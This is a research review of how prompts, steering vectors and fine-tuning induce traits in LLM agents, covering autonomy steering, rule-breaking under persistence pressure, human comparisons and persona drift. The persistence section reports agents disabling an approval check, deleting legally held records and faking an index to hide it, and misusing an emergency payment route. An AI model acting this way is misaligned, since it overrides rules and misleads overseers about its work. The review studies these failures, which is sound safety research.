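The steered agents worked on 50 tasks in coding, research, communication and data analysis. They could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, the agent asked 52 questions over the 50 tasks and made 15 other tool calls, so 78% of its calls were questions. With autonomy steering at a strength of 2, it asked 6 questions and made 105 other calls, which reduced the share of questions to 5%.

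If each vector controlled one trait, its largest effect should be on the behavior it was named for. The table shows each vector's effects at a strength of 2, as Cohen's d:

| Vector | Never asked the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that ran code or wrote files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
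| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user questions. For persistence and risk-taking, this effect was far larger than the intended one, and the persistence vector actually made the agent stop sooner. Even the deference vector reduced questions, possibly because its training prompts treated deference as following instructions literally and not challenging the user, which an agent can do without asking anything.

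A researcher who had tested only the autonomy vector, and measured only autonomy, would have concluded that it controlled that trait. A vector is named after the text used to make it, but its effects on behavior may be broader or quite different. An operator who wanted a more persistent agent could end up with one that no longer checks with anyone before acting.

Yap concludes that the vectors mostly control a single tendency to act independently rather than defer to the user, but this goes too far for the persistence and risk-taking vectors. Those two mainly stopped the agent from asking the user questions, without significantly increasing its other tool calls. An agent that used no tools still counted as autonomous, because it had not asked the user anything. Only the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors clearly led the agent to act instead of asking.

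The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors also led to different kinds of action. Under autonomy steering, 48% of tool calls ran code. Under tool-use steering at a strength of 3, 88% were web searches. The deference vector, applied only while the model read the prompt, led to a more even mix. Some of the intended differences between the traits may therefore still show in what the agent does once it stops asking questions.

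The vectors had a shared effect despite being nearly perpendicular to one another, although their angles are hard to compare because most of them acted at different layers. Yap suggests that several separate changes inside the model lead to the same behavior. Asking could also be the easiest action to disrupt because it is the model's most common one. Yap did not try steering with random vectors, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

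The risk-taking vector came from the same layer as the tool-use vector and predicted the type of prompt equally well (R² of about 0.79 for both), but it did not make the agent take bolder actions instead of asking. Frising and Balcells encountered the same problem with questionnaires.

### Persistence and impossible tasks

Conscientious people tend to finish what they start, and they also tend to follow rules. Usually they can do both. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, designed three tasks in which an agent could not:

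- Shrink a record store below its size limit, when that requires deleting records under a legal hold.
- Release new software, when the manager who must approve it has not done so.
- Send a partner a customer list, when a privacy policy forbids sharing some of the names.

The agent could always stop and report the problem. In one condition, the researchers added the line "See this through to completion" to the task and instructed the agent not to leave it unfinished. Whenever the agent tried to stop early, the software prompted it to continue, up to six times.

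This raised the share of runs with a violation from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open models, and from zero to 27.1% for the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents switched off the approval check and released the software. One deleted protected records and filled the index with invented entries to make the records look intact. Even the runs behind the lower rates were under some pressure, because the agent software included its own instruction to keep working.

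Developers have a good reason to use such instructions. On a set of hard optimization problems, the same setup raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%.

Lee and colleagues also simulated users who replied during the task. For the open models, a user who asked the agent to justify each step reduced violations to 41.7%, and a message that read only "(No user response.)" reduced them to 47.2%. A user who expressed trust left them at 65.3%. These conditions also paused the agent for approval before its first change. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the interruptions rather than from the questioning that the researchers emphasize. The expression of trust seems to have undone that improvement.

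### Rules in documents and rules from the user

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from the same team, tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios. The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's own instruction, and in both cases the user had no authority to waive it.

| Location of the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
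|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents mostly knew the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the agent had displayed the rule before first using any of the organization's work tools. In 87 of 98 cases in a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to make a research payment that needed two signatures but had only one. It stopped twice. After the second reminder, it noted that an emergency payment option was only for resending returned payments, then used it anyway.

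Rule violations depended most on the choice of model, then on where the rule appeared, and least on persistence. With persistence, violations of document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Half of the runs that broke a rule only with persistence did so before any reminder, so repeated reminders can't explain all of the increase. Reminders that contained only an automated notice, without telling the agent to continue, had almost no effect. The instruction to finish seems to have made the difference.

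### Why persistence is not conscientiousness

These experiments did not induce a Big Five trait. The prompts order the agent to complete a task and do not describe a personality. The agent breaks a rule to obey that order, as the instruction-following account would predict. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the agents also became more organized or careful, as they might if the setup had changed something like conscientiousness.

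Persistence is also only one part of conscientiousness. Psychologists usually include dutifulness and deliberation too, which should make someone more likely to stop at a legal hold. A persona that stressed achievement might therefore increase violations, while one that stressed duty might reduce them. Lee and colleagues likewise don't claim that their setup is equivalent to the persistence that developers train into models. They connect that trained persistence with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing evaluation tasks, some of which may have had no solution.

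Direct tests of conscientiousness and rule-following are scarce. None of the experiments described here gave an agent with a conscientious or careless persona both real tools and a rule it could break. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues steered a small model toward conscientiousness, which improved its scores for managing responsibilities, but only in written scenarios.

Research on why agents break rules has mostly varied their circumstances. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 210 workplace tasks, varying the supervisor's demands, the other agents' attitudes and the agent's stored memories. Agents disclosed restricted information in 16.5% of cases when none of these influences was negative and in 60.1% when two were. The rate was 50.3% when all three were negative, so the effects did not simply add up. The negative memories, which could include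 resentment toward the workplace, come closest to an induced disposition, but some also recorded earlier occasions when acting first had been normal, which are more like examples to copy. In the purchasing tasks of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents under pressure weighed compliance against saving the company money and openly justified their violations.

Unfinished-Bench could supply the missing test if researchers gave agents personas instead of its instruction to finish. The personas would be hard-working, dutiful or careless, and none would mention rules or completing tasks. The agents would need working tools, because what a model writes can differ from what it does. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B refused requests when they could only reply in text, but often carried out the forbidden action when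 given the same prompts and tools.

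## Whether induced traits reproduce human patterns of behavior

Some researchers use agents with assigned personalities as stand-ins for people, for example to try out a survey or simulate a negotiation. This works only if a trait affects the agent's behavior much as it affects a person's. Agents can match people by three standards:

- Direction: agreeable agents cooperate more than disagreeable ones, as agreeable people do.
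- Size: the difference is about as large as it is in people.
- Pattern: traits that hardly matter in people hardly matter in agents, and each trait matters in the same situations.

Matching the direction of a human association between a trait and a behavior is the easiest standard to meet, because guessing gets it right half the time. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues found that about 52% of the significant associations had the expected direction, though they mostly tested models without an assigned personality.

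### How much personality matters in people

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of people playing economic games. The table shows how three traits correlated with generous or cooperative behavior, corrected for unreliable measurement. Honesty-humility comes from a six-factor alternative to the Big Five and covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed.

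| Game and role | Agreeableness | Honesty-humility | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.20 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Trust game, investor | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| Trust game, trustee | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and similar games | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| All games | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.16 |

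These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.12 means that agreeableness explains about 1.4% of the variance in generosity. If both measures are normally distributed, the more agreeable of two random people is also the more generous one only about 54% of the time. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* cites a higher average of 0.20 for agreeableness in the dictator game, close to the 0.21 average for effects in social and personality psychology as a whole.

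Openness had a correlation of 0.07 across all games, while extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism had almost none. *Personality and prosocial behavior*, a separate analysis of 15 experiments, also found effects only for agreeableness and openness. An agent whose cooperation depends heavily on its neuroticism therefore does not match the human pattern, even if the link sounds plausible.

A trait's effect also depends on the game. Honest and humble people give more in the dictator game, where nothing stops them from keeping all the money, but behave like everyone else when they respond to an offer in the ultimatum game, where they have nobody to exploit. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait affects behavior only when the situation gives it an opportunity to do so.

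Personality is more strongly linked to risk propensity, a person's general willingness to take risks. Highhouse, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Is risk propensity unique from the big five factors of personality?*, combined 133 samples and found the highest correlation for openness, at 0.30, followed by extraversion, at about 0.24. The five traits together explained 22% of the variance in risk propensity. The correlation between prompted openness and GPT-4o's risk-taking with gains was 0.63, about twice the human figure for openness, but the GPT-4o result came from choices between gambles rather than a measure of general willingness.

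### Matching the direction on capability tests

Chen, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether induced traits affect a model's abilities in the way personality theory predicts, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They looked for neurons that were active more often in text from one end of a trait than in text from the other. They then strengthened or suppressed those neurons while small open models took six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

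Of 19 comparisons between the high and low ends of a trait, 14 (74%) went in the direction expected from research on people. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least 14 matches about 3% of the time, but they were not independent because they used the same models and tests. The paper's match rates for individual traits (87.5% for openness, 87.5% for conscientiousness and 57.1% for neuroticism) are inconsistent with the total of 14 out of 19. The openness rate is also described as covering eight benchmarks, although the study used six.

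Even taken at face value, 14 matches are weak evidence of human-like traits. The predictions were that high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion would help and high neuroticism would hurt. A model that performed worse when steered toward any undesirable trait would match all of these predictions.

The steering also had large effects that did not depend on the trait. In the four models with seven to nine billion parameters, all ten personas raised average instruction-following scores by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points and lowered scores on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Because high and low conscientiousness both impaired reasoning, the cause is probably the steering itself. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the effects on reasoning almost disappeared, so these results may not apply to today's much larger models.

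### Cooperation when agents can move away

*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) compares agents with people who had played a similar game. The study placed 100 agents, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a two-dimensional space. At each of 500 steps, each agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect, then played a prisoner's dilemma with every agent nearby. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each Big Five trait.

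When agents could remember their last encounter with each neighbor, their traits mostly correlated with behavior in the same direction as in people. Agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and moved less (−0.22), while extraverted agents moved more (0.58).

The sizes of the correlations match much less well. Thielmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between people's agreeableness and their cooperation in such games, about an eighth of the agents' 0.55. The simulation averaged 500 decisions per agent, which could explain part of the gap, since averages are less noisy than single choices. But Thielmann and colleagues cite test–retest correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 for people's behavior in games, and even at a reliability of 0.70, removing all the noise would raise 0.07 only to 0.07/√0.70 ≈ 0.08. The prompt is a more likely cause, because it asked agents to explain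 each decision in terms of their personality, which encourages them to act on the trait.

Induced neuroticism did not reproduce the human pattern. Neurotic people in this game often switched between cooperating and defecting, as if by trial and error. Neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents, cooperated less (−0.23) and moved away from their neighbors. This is a sensible way to avoid losses. Before an adjustment for distance, an agent loses 1 point when both players defect and 2 points when it cooperates and its neighbor defects, but it loses nothing when it is alone. The agents' behavior seems to reflect reasoning about what a cautious character should do, rather than the less orderly behavior of neurotic people. The human result is also an uncertain benchmark, since the links between personality and behavior varied between groups of participants.

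Cooperation also fell as agents remembered more, from an average of 90% with no memory to 26% with one remembered encounter per neighbor and 8% with three. Hishiki and colleagues reported the trait correlations only for agents that remembered one encounter, so we can't tell whether personality matters in the same situations for agents as for people.

### Why the effects are too strong

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, found even higher correlations when they used agents with 32 different personas to test chatbots. Each agent talked to a chatbot and recorded its own trust, frustration and engagement as they talked. Assigned agreeableness correlated at 0.754 with gains in trust, and neuroticism correlated at 0.756 with peak frustration. With 32 personas, the 95% interval for the first correlation is about 0.55 to 0.87, far above the correlation of 0.09 between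 agreeableness and the amount people send in a trust game.

Jung and Na take this as a sign that the personas produce real differences in evaluation behavior, but they partly built the result into the system. After every reply, the system updated the agent's emotions based on its Big Five profile. They write that a highly neurotic agent can't drift toward calm because the system keeps raising its frustration. Extraversion was almost unrelated to engagement (0.057), though, so the design did not guarantee every link.

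As with Cohen's d, a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the trait had a large effect. The agents' agreeableness scores ranged only from 0.38 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average trust varied by only 9.6% between agents. The correlation was high because little besides agreeableness made the agents differ in trust.

The same thing can happen when agents give away money. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in agreeableness raises a gift by b dollars, and everything else that affects gifts has a standard deviation of s dollars. The correlation is

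r = b / √(b² + s²)

| Invented example | b | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $2.00 | $16.50 | 0.12 |
| Agents with the same effect but less variation | $2.00 | $1.75 | 0.75 |
| Agents with the same variation but a larger effect | $18.70 | $16.50 | 0.75 |

A stereotype could produce both kinds of exaggeration. Stories and psychology textbooks often describe agreeable people doing agreeable things, and less often describe a kind person who keeps the money because the rent is due. A model trained on such text would get the direction of a trait's effect right. But how much a real person gives also depends on their finances, mood, habits and opinion of the experiment. A short persona prompt includes none of these, so the trait has too much influence on the character's choices, and two characters with the same trait behave too much alike.

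Earlier studies of simulated survey respondents found similar problems. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models caricature social groups and that their answers vary less than people's. But models do not always exaggerate. In Huang and Hadfi's bargaining experiment, agreeableness correlated at only −0.26 with a GPT-4 seller's gain.

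### The same dispute between people and between agents

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides the closest comparison with people. The study used 248 conversations in which two people played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey bought for a sick nephew. They had to settle a refund, negative reviews and apologies. Pairs of LLM agents then had the same dispute, with trait levels drawn from the distribution among the human participants.

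More agreeable agents got significantly worse results in all three models tested: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No trait significantly predicted people's results, but 248 conversations may have been too few to detect an effect as small as those in the economic games, so agreeableness may still worsen people's results.

Neuroticism was the only trait linked to people's acceptance of offers. Neurotic people accepted less often, and people facing a neurotic partner accepted more often. None of the models showed this pattern. However, both human results had p-values of about 0.025 and may be due to chance, given how many traits and outcomes were tested.

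The conversations also developed differently. Kwon and colleagues classified proposals, concessions and statements of need as cooperative, and threats and appeals to rights as competitive.

| Response | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative reply to a cooperative turn | 69.2% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Competitive reply to a competitive turn | 34.8% | 48.8% | 13.1% | 26.4% |
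| Competitive reply to any other turn | 22.7% | 41.7% | 10.9% | 16.5% |

In simulated disputes between buyers and sellers, GPT-4o mini escalated almost twice as often as people did, and Claude half as often. People usually began with the facts and moved on to proposals and concessions, while most of the models made proposals from the start and conceded earlier. GPT-4o mini sellers scored about 34 points more than buyers, while Claude sellers scored about 24 points less and human sellers about 6 points less. With differences this large, the outcome of a simulated dispute may depend more on the choice of model than on personality.

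People's personalities should show less when a situation largely dictates what to do. Agents can match this pattern in their wording without matching it in their decisions. Han, Kwon and Gratch ran a personality classifier on agents' messages, and it separated high from low traits most clearly when the agents were getting acquainted and less clearly when they negotiated. But in the study's refund dispute, agreeable buyers still conceded far more than disagreeable ones.

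### New questions, new wording and real survey answers

A persona effect that matches people in one experiment may not hold for other questions, prompts or models. In September 2026, Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* with 57 attributes, including psychological traits, values and demographics. They used open models with seven to nine billion parameters and measured how much changing one attribute shifts the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B. If a risk-tolerant persona chooses A 80% of the time and a cautious one 50%, the odds are 4 and 1, so the effect is ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39.

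Zhou and colleagues then compared these effects before and after instruction tuning. On average, tuning multiplied the effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of tuning strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Using a separate multiplier for each combination, rather than one for all of them, slightly reduced the typical error in predicting OLMo-3's answers to new questions, from 1.054 to 1.010.

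The patterns transferred poorly between models. The researchers used one model's multipliers to predict another's effects, adjusting only the multipliers' overall strength. These predictions were worse than those from a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. When the prompt was reworded, multipliers measured with the old wording were less accurate than newly measured ones in all six models tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often reduced accuracy less. A persona effect measured with one prompt on one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's behavior, whether or not it matches human behavior.

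When Zhou and colleagues added a trait statement to a full personal profile, the statement's effect in base models was only 2% to 10% as large as when it was used alone. This fits the idea that short personas exaggerate a trait because they leave out everything else about a person. But the longer prompt or the statement's position could also have weakened the effect.

The researchers also compared models with people using American opinion surveys, with personas that described demographic groups rather than personality traits. The models were right only 57% to 70% of the time about which of two groups was more likely to give a particular answer. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on this 95% of the time, so survey noise explains little of the models' error.

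In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas predicted human answers worse. The more responsive version was always the trained one, so another effect of the training may explain the worse predictions. Most of this decline disappeared when the researchers divided each model's log-odds by a constant fitted to human answers. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of one group and 60% of another will say yes. Dividing the log-odds by 4 changes these predictions to 63% and 53%. This correction can shrink an exaggerated difference, but it can't reverse the difference if the second group is actually more likely to say yes.

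### What this means for simulated participants

Agents with induced traits can suggest hypotheses for human experiments, but they are a poor source of effect sizes. A human experiment would need about 24 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.55 from the simulated population, but about 1,600 if the true correlation is 0.07.

Adding personal details doesn't reliably solve the problem. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B up to eight facts, such as age, income and religion, about each of many World Values Survey respondents. Overall, these facts did not clearly improve the models' predictions of people's answers, and often made them worse. Results for most questions changed little, but a few questions and underrepresented groups accounted for a disproportionate share of the distortion. A researcher studying a minority group could miss these errors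 by looking only at average accuracy.

Human data from the same kind of task can correct some exaggeration. In Zhou and colleagues' survey tests, correcting with 32 questions whose human answers were known worked almost as well as correcting with 84. After correction, prompts with personas predicted human answers better than prompts without them, but the models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between a 50/50 guess and the human distributions. Researchers who use agents to predict human answers should therefore check them against human answers left out of the correction, and compare the spread of answers within each group as well as the averages.

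## How long an induced trait lasts

Most experiments on induced traits last for one question or a short game, but an operator may need a cautious agent to stay cautious for hundreds of steps. Persona drift is a gradual change in the character a model displays as a conversation or task grows longer. Suppose a negotiating agent has an agreeable persona. Three different things could happen over a long series of deals:

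- The tone fades. The agent stops sounding warm, whether or not its offers change.
- The decisions revert. The agent still sounds warm but makes the same offers as an agent with no persona.
- The situation overrides the trait. The agent stops conceding to a partner who has cheated it, but would still concede to a new one.

An agent induced to be agreeable hasn't necessarily lost the trait if it stops conceding to a partner who cheats, since agreeable people also stop conceding to cheats. Researchers could check whether the trait remains by testing the agent again with a new partner. Most studies of trait drift measure only text, so they mainly detect changes in tone.

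### Measuring drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French or to play a character. In each round, the researchers replaced one message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on and gradually adopted its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds.

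A program can detect French, but a persona is harder to score. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask an agent about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again after t turns. They then compare the answers:

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ and Aₜ are the two answers, and E turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the drift is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

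This formula measures changes in text rather than changes in choices. "I would give the stranger $50" and "I would give the stranger $5" are almost identical, so the distance between them would probably be small even though the gift fell by 90%. If an agent made the same choice but explained it in different words, the distance could be much larger.

Changes in an agent's questionnaire scores don't reliably show how its decisions have changed. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave agents life events and measured how their Big Five scores and their decisions in written scenarios changed. Across eight models, the correlation between the two changes was only 0.003 to 0.105.

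### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott and HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The models' Big Five scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a persona, especially when the user wanted help. Even the longest conversation filled only about three-quarters of the model's context window, so the models hadn't run out of room for the persona.

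Refusals are the best evidence here that behavior also reverts. At first, models in character complied with more harmful requests than models without a persona, but their refusal rate rose toward the usual level as the conversations grew longer. Safety training targets this behavior, though, so it may return sooner than a model's usual way of dividing money. The return to normal was also incomplete, because models in character started out refusing more harmless requests than usual, and in the interviews they refused even more as time went on.

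### Coding sessions and the default assistant

A model's default persona, the helpful assistant, comes from training and needs no prompt. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this persona lasts through long programming sessions. The main test used a real session from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked a test question in the copy and then deleted the copy. This kept the questions from influencing later behavior, which questionnaires did when Kocielnik and colleagues left them in the conversation. For comparison, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A model judge rated how much each answer sounded like the default assistant on a scale from 0 to 3.

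In 17 of 23 models, the average rating was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Models differed widely, even within one company. Claude Haiku 4.5's rating fell by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed. In one example, a model named Python as its favorite programming language after the real session but denied having preferences after the filler.

The models that changed did so early in the 9,643 steps. In a closer look at the first 1,500, some models shifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the models seem to have been responding to programming work in general rather than to a long shared history. The main tests used only about 30,000 characters of text,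 though Ding and colleagues found the same pattern with untruncated sessions.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the 57-session test, the average difference for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and judges from five model families disagreed about its direction. In a September 2026 extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

When a session becomes too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction didn't reliably reset the persona. Across 169 compactions, the average difference changed by −0.03 points.

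A reminder of about 78 tokens raised the ratings almost to the maximum in nearly all models. However, it included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which almost supplies the right answer to a question about favorites. It also contained an example of correctly formatted output. When the researchers tested other output formats, a similar message with no persona content worked just as well. The reminder may therefore have worked mostly by getting the models to follow instructions again.

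We can't infer from these results how fast an induced trait fades. A model that starts naming favorite languages is moving away from its trained character, while the fictional characters faded toward it. The study also measured how models described themselves, not whether they became more generous or reckless. Its methods are still useful for studying induced traits, especially testing on copies and comparing with filler. The warning about compaction also applies, and the problem could be worse for an induced trait, because the summary might leave out a persona that is in an ordinary message and not the system prompt.

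### Personas that leave the prompt

Sometimes a persona disappears because the software stops sending it to the model. In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the agent's software, which put the persona in the system prompt at the start of a session but left it out on later turns. Those turns still included the earlier conversation, which mentioned Paul, but not the instruction to be Paul.

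In a controlled version, the agent lost its persona in 37 of 40 sessions when the persona prompt was missing from later turns, and in none of 20 when the prompt was always present. A single automated status check was enough to cause the loss, and further checks didn't make it more likely. But the agent kept the persona without the prompt in all 20 sessions where it had just had a friendly exchange with a person, so conversation history can maintain a persona for a while. Putting the prompt back restored the persona in every session in which Fraile Navarro tried it.

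The loss of the prompt could also go unnoticed. Some agents that had lost it went back to chatting normally after a user corrected them, but when asked who they were, only one of these 18 still identified primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. The study tested identity, not decisions, but it shows why an operator should check what text the model receives before attributing a change in persona to drift.

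Agents can also rewrite their own personas. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 competed for water and could edit a file describing their values and moral limits. They added 111 new limits, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. In one run, even the ruthless agents gained limits. Training may have inclined them toward better behavior, but the software also repeatedly prompted them to compare their old and new selves, which encourages revision. Ng and colleagues stress that a change in the file doesn't show that the agent acts differently.

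### Why traits might fade

Induced traits may fade because the model's attention to the system prompt weakens. When a model writes a token, it gives different weights to earlier parts of the text. Li and colleagues found that the weight on the system prompt dropped from turn to turn in Llama 2 7B. The weight stayed nearly level within each turn, so the growing amount of text can't fully explain the drop. The measurement came from one of the model's many attention heads, and it shows only that attention and obedience to the prompt fell together.

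Imitation is a better-supported explanation. A model continues patterns in the text, including its own earlier actions. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents that pursue goals in a stock-trading simulation, filled the conversation with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. With more examples, the agent strayed further from its goal. The study concludes that pattern-matching matters more than distance from the instructions.

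*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation with newer models. On their own, these models almost never strayed from their goal over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had strayed, many continued its mistakes. In another test, the goal in the system prompt changed after 15 steps from maximizing profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched.

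A model's imitation of its own earlier turns could make a trait last or fade. An agent that has made twenty generous offers may keep making them after its persona is gone. Twenty turns of ordinary assistant answers may instead lead it to drop the persona, which would help explain why the fictional characters faded faster when users asked for practical help.

Training may also pull a model back toward its assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models while they played 275 roles and while they answered normally. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal answers to get a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at a given moment.

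The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. Programming and writing tasks kept them near the assistant end of the axis. Conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature moved them far from it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. The movement looks more like a response to the situation than a gradual decay. The results also show that any pull toward the assistant end is weak enough for an ordinary conversation to overcome.

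Other agents can also change a model's style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its answers settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Researchers call this endpoint an attractor state. When different models debated, they moved toward each other's styles, but unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The main measure was again distance between texts, and no model had an induced personality trait. Still, an agent induced to be agreeable might lose that tone in the same way if its partner had a stronger style.

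### Decisions over many steps

Prompted traits can keep affecting decisions over many rounds. Okada and colleagues' risk personas still led to clearly different choices in the second half of 120 foraging rounds. Sakai and colleagues' least agreeable GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents defected in all ten rounds of every prisoner's dilemma.

*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether an induced trait persists in decisions. On each of 102 trading days, four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose whether to buy, hold or sell a stock. They had an overconfident, loss-averse or herding persona, or no persona. With a simple prompt, every persona changed the pattern of trades compared with no persona.

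Some of these effects lasted because the model followed a fixed rule. Gemini with the overconfident persona bought Tesla stock every day in all five runs, whatever the news. But GPT-5.4-mini with the same persona traded so differently between runs that its final returns on Tesla had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The loss-averse persona should have made models hold more often after a loss than after a gain, but none of the differences from the models without a persona were statistically significant.

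Wang and colleagues mainly report results for whole runs, so we can't tell whether the personas had less effect on day 100 than on day 1. The design may also have prevented one kind of fading. They describe each day's prompt as combining the persona with that day's news and prices and a short summary of the last trade. If the models didn't also see the earlier days, the amount of text between the persona and each decision didn't build up over the run.

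Han, Kwon and Gratch show decisions turn by turn. In their refund dispute, the gap between agreeable and disagreeable buyers widened as the conversation went on. But the curves show the total conceded so far, so an agent that gave up 40% early and then refused to move would stay at 40%, even if its agreeableness had disappeared. The amount conceded in each turn would be a better measure of whether the trait lasted.

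### Prompts, reminders, steering and fine-tuning

How long an induced trait lasts probably depends on the method used to induce it, but no study in this report compares all the main methods on the same decisions.

| Method | Why the trait might last | Evidence over many turns or steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt at the start | The text stays in the conversation | Fictional characters faded over 100 rounds, but risk personas lasted for 120 foraging rounds |
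| Repeated reminders | A fresh copy appears near the latest message | One reminder restored the assistant's tone; trading personas, apparently repeated daily, were often rigid or unstable |
| Steering at every token | It doesn't depend on the model reading an instruction | Honesty lasted 5 turns and compassion 10 |
| Fine-tuning | The change is in the model's parameters | Even the trained assistant persona shifted in coding sessions |

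Reminders are easy to add, but each one is another instruction. If an agent becomes generous again after reading "remember that you are generous", this shows that it still follows instructions and is not evidence that the trait lasted.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or to dismiss upset users, then steered it toward honesty or compassion. Steering at a fixed strength kept the trait but made the model repeat itself, and its compassionate answers became less coherent over ten turns. Correcting only the tokens whose activations fell short of a threshold worked better. In *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors must deceive the other players, steering toward honesty this way cut the impostors' win rate from 51% to as little as 5%. The trait therefore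 affected the outcome of a longer interaction, although an impostor might lose simply because it admits what it is.

Lu and colleagues use a similar method, activation capping, to keep a model near the assistant persona:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

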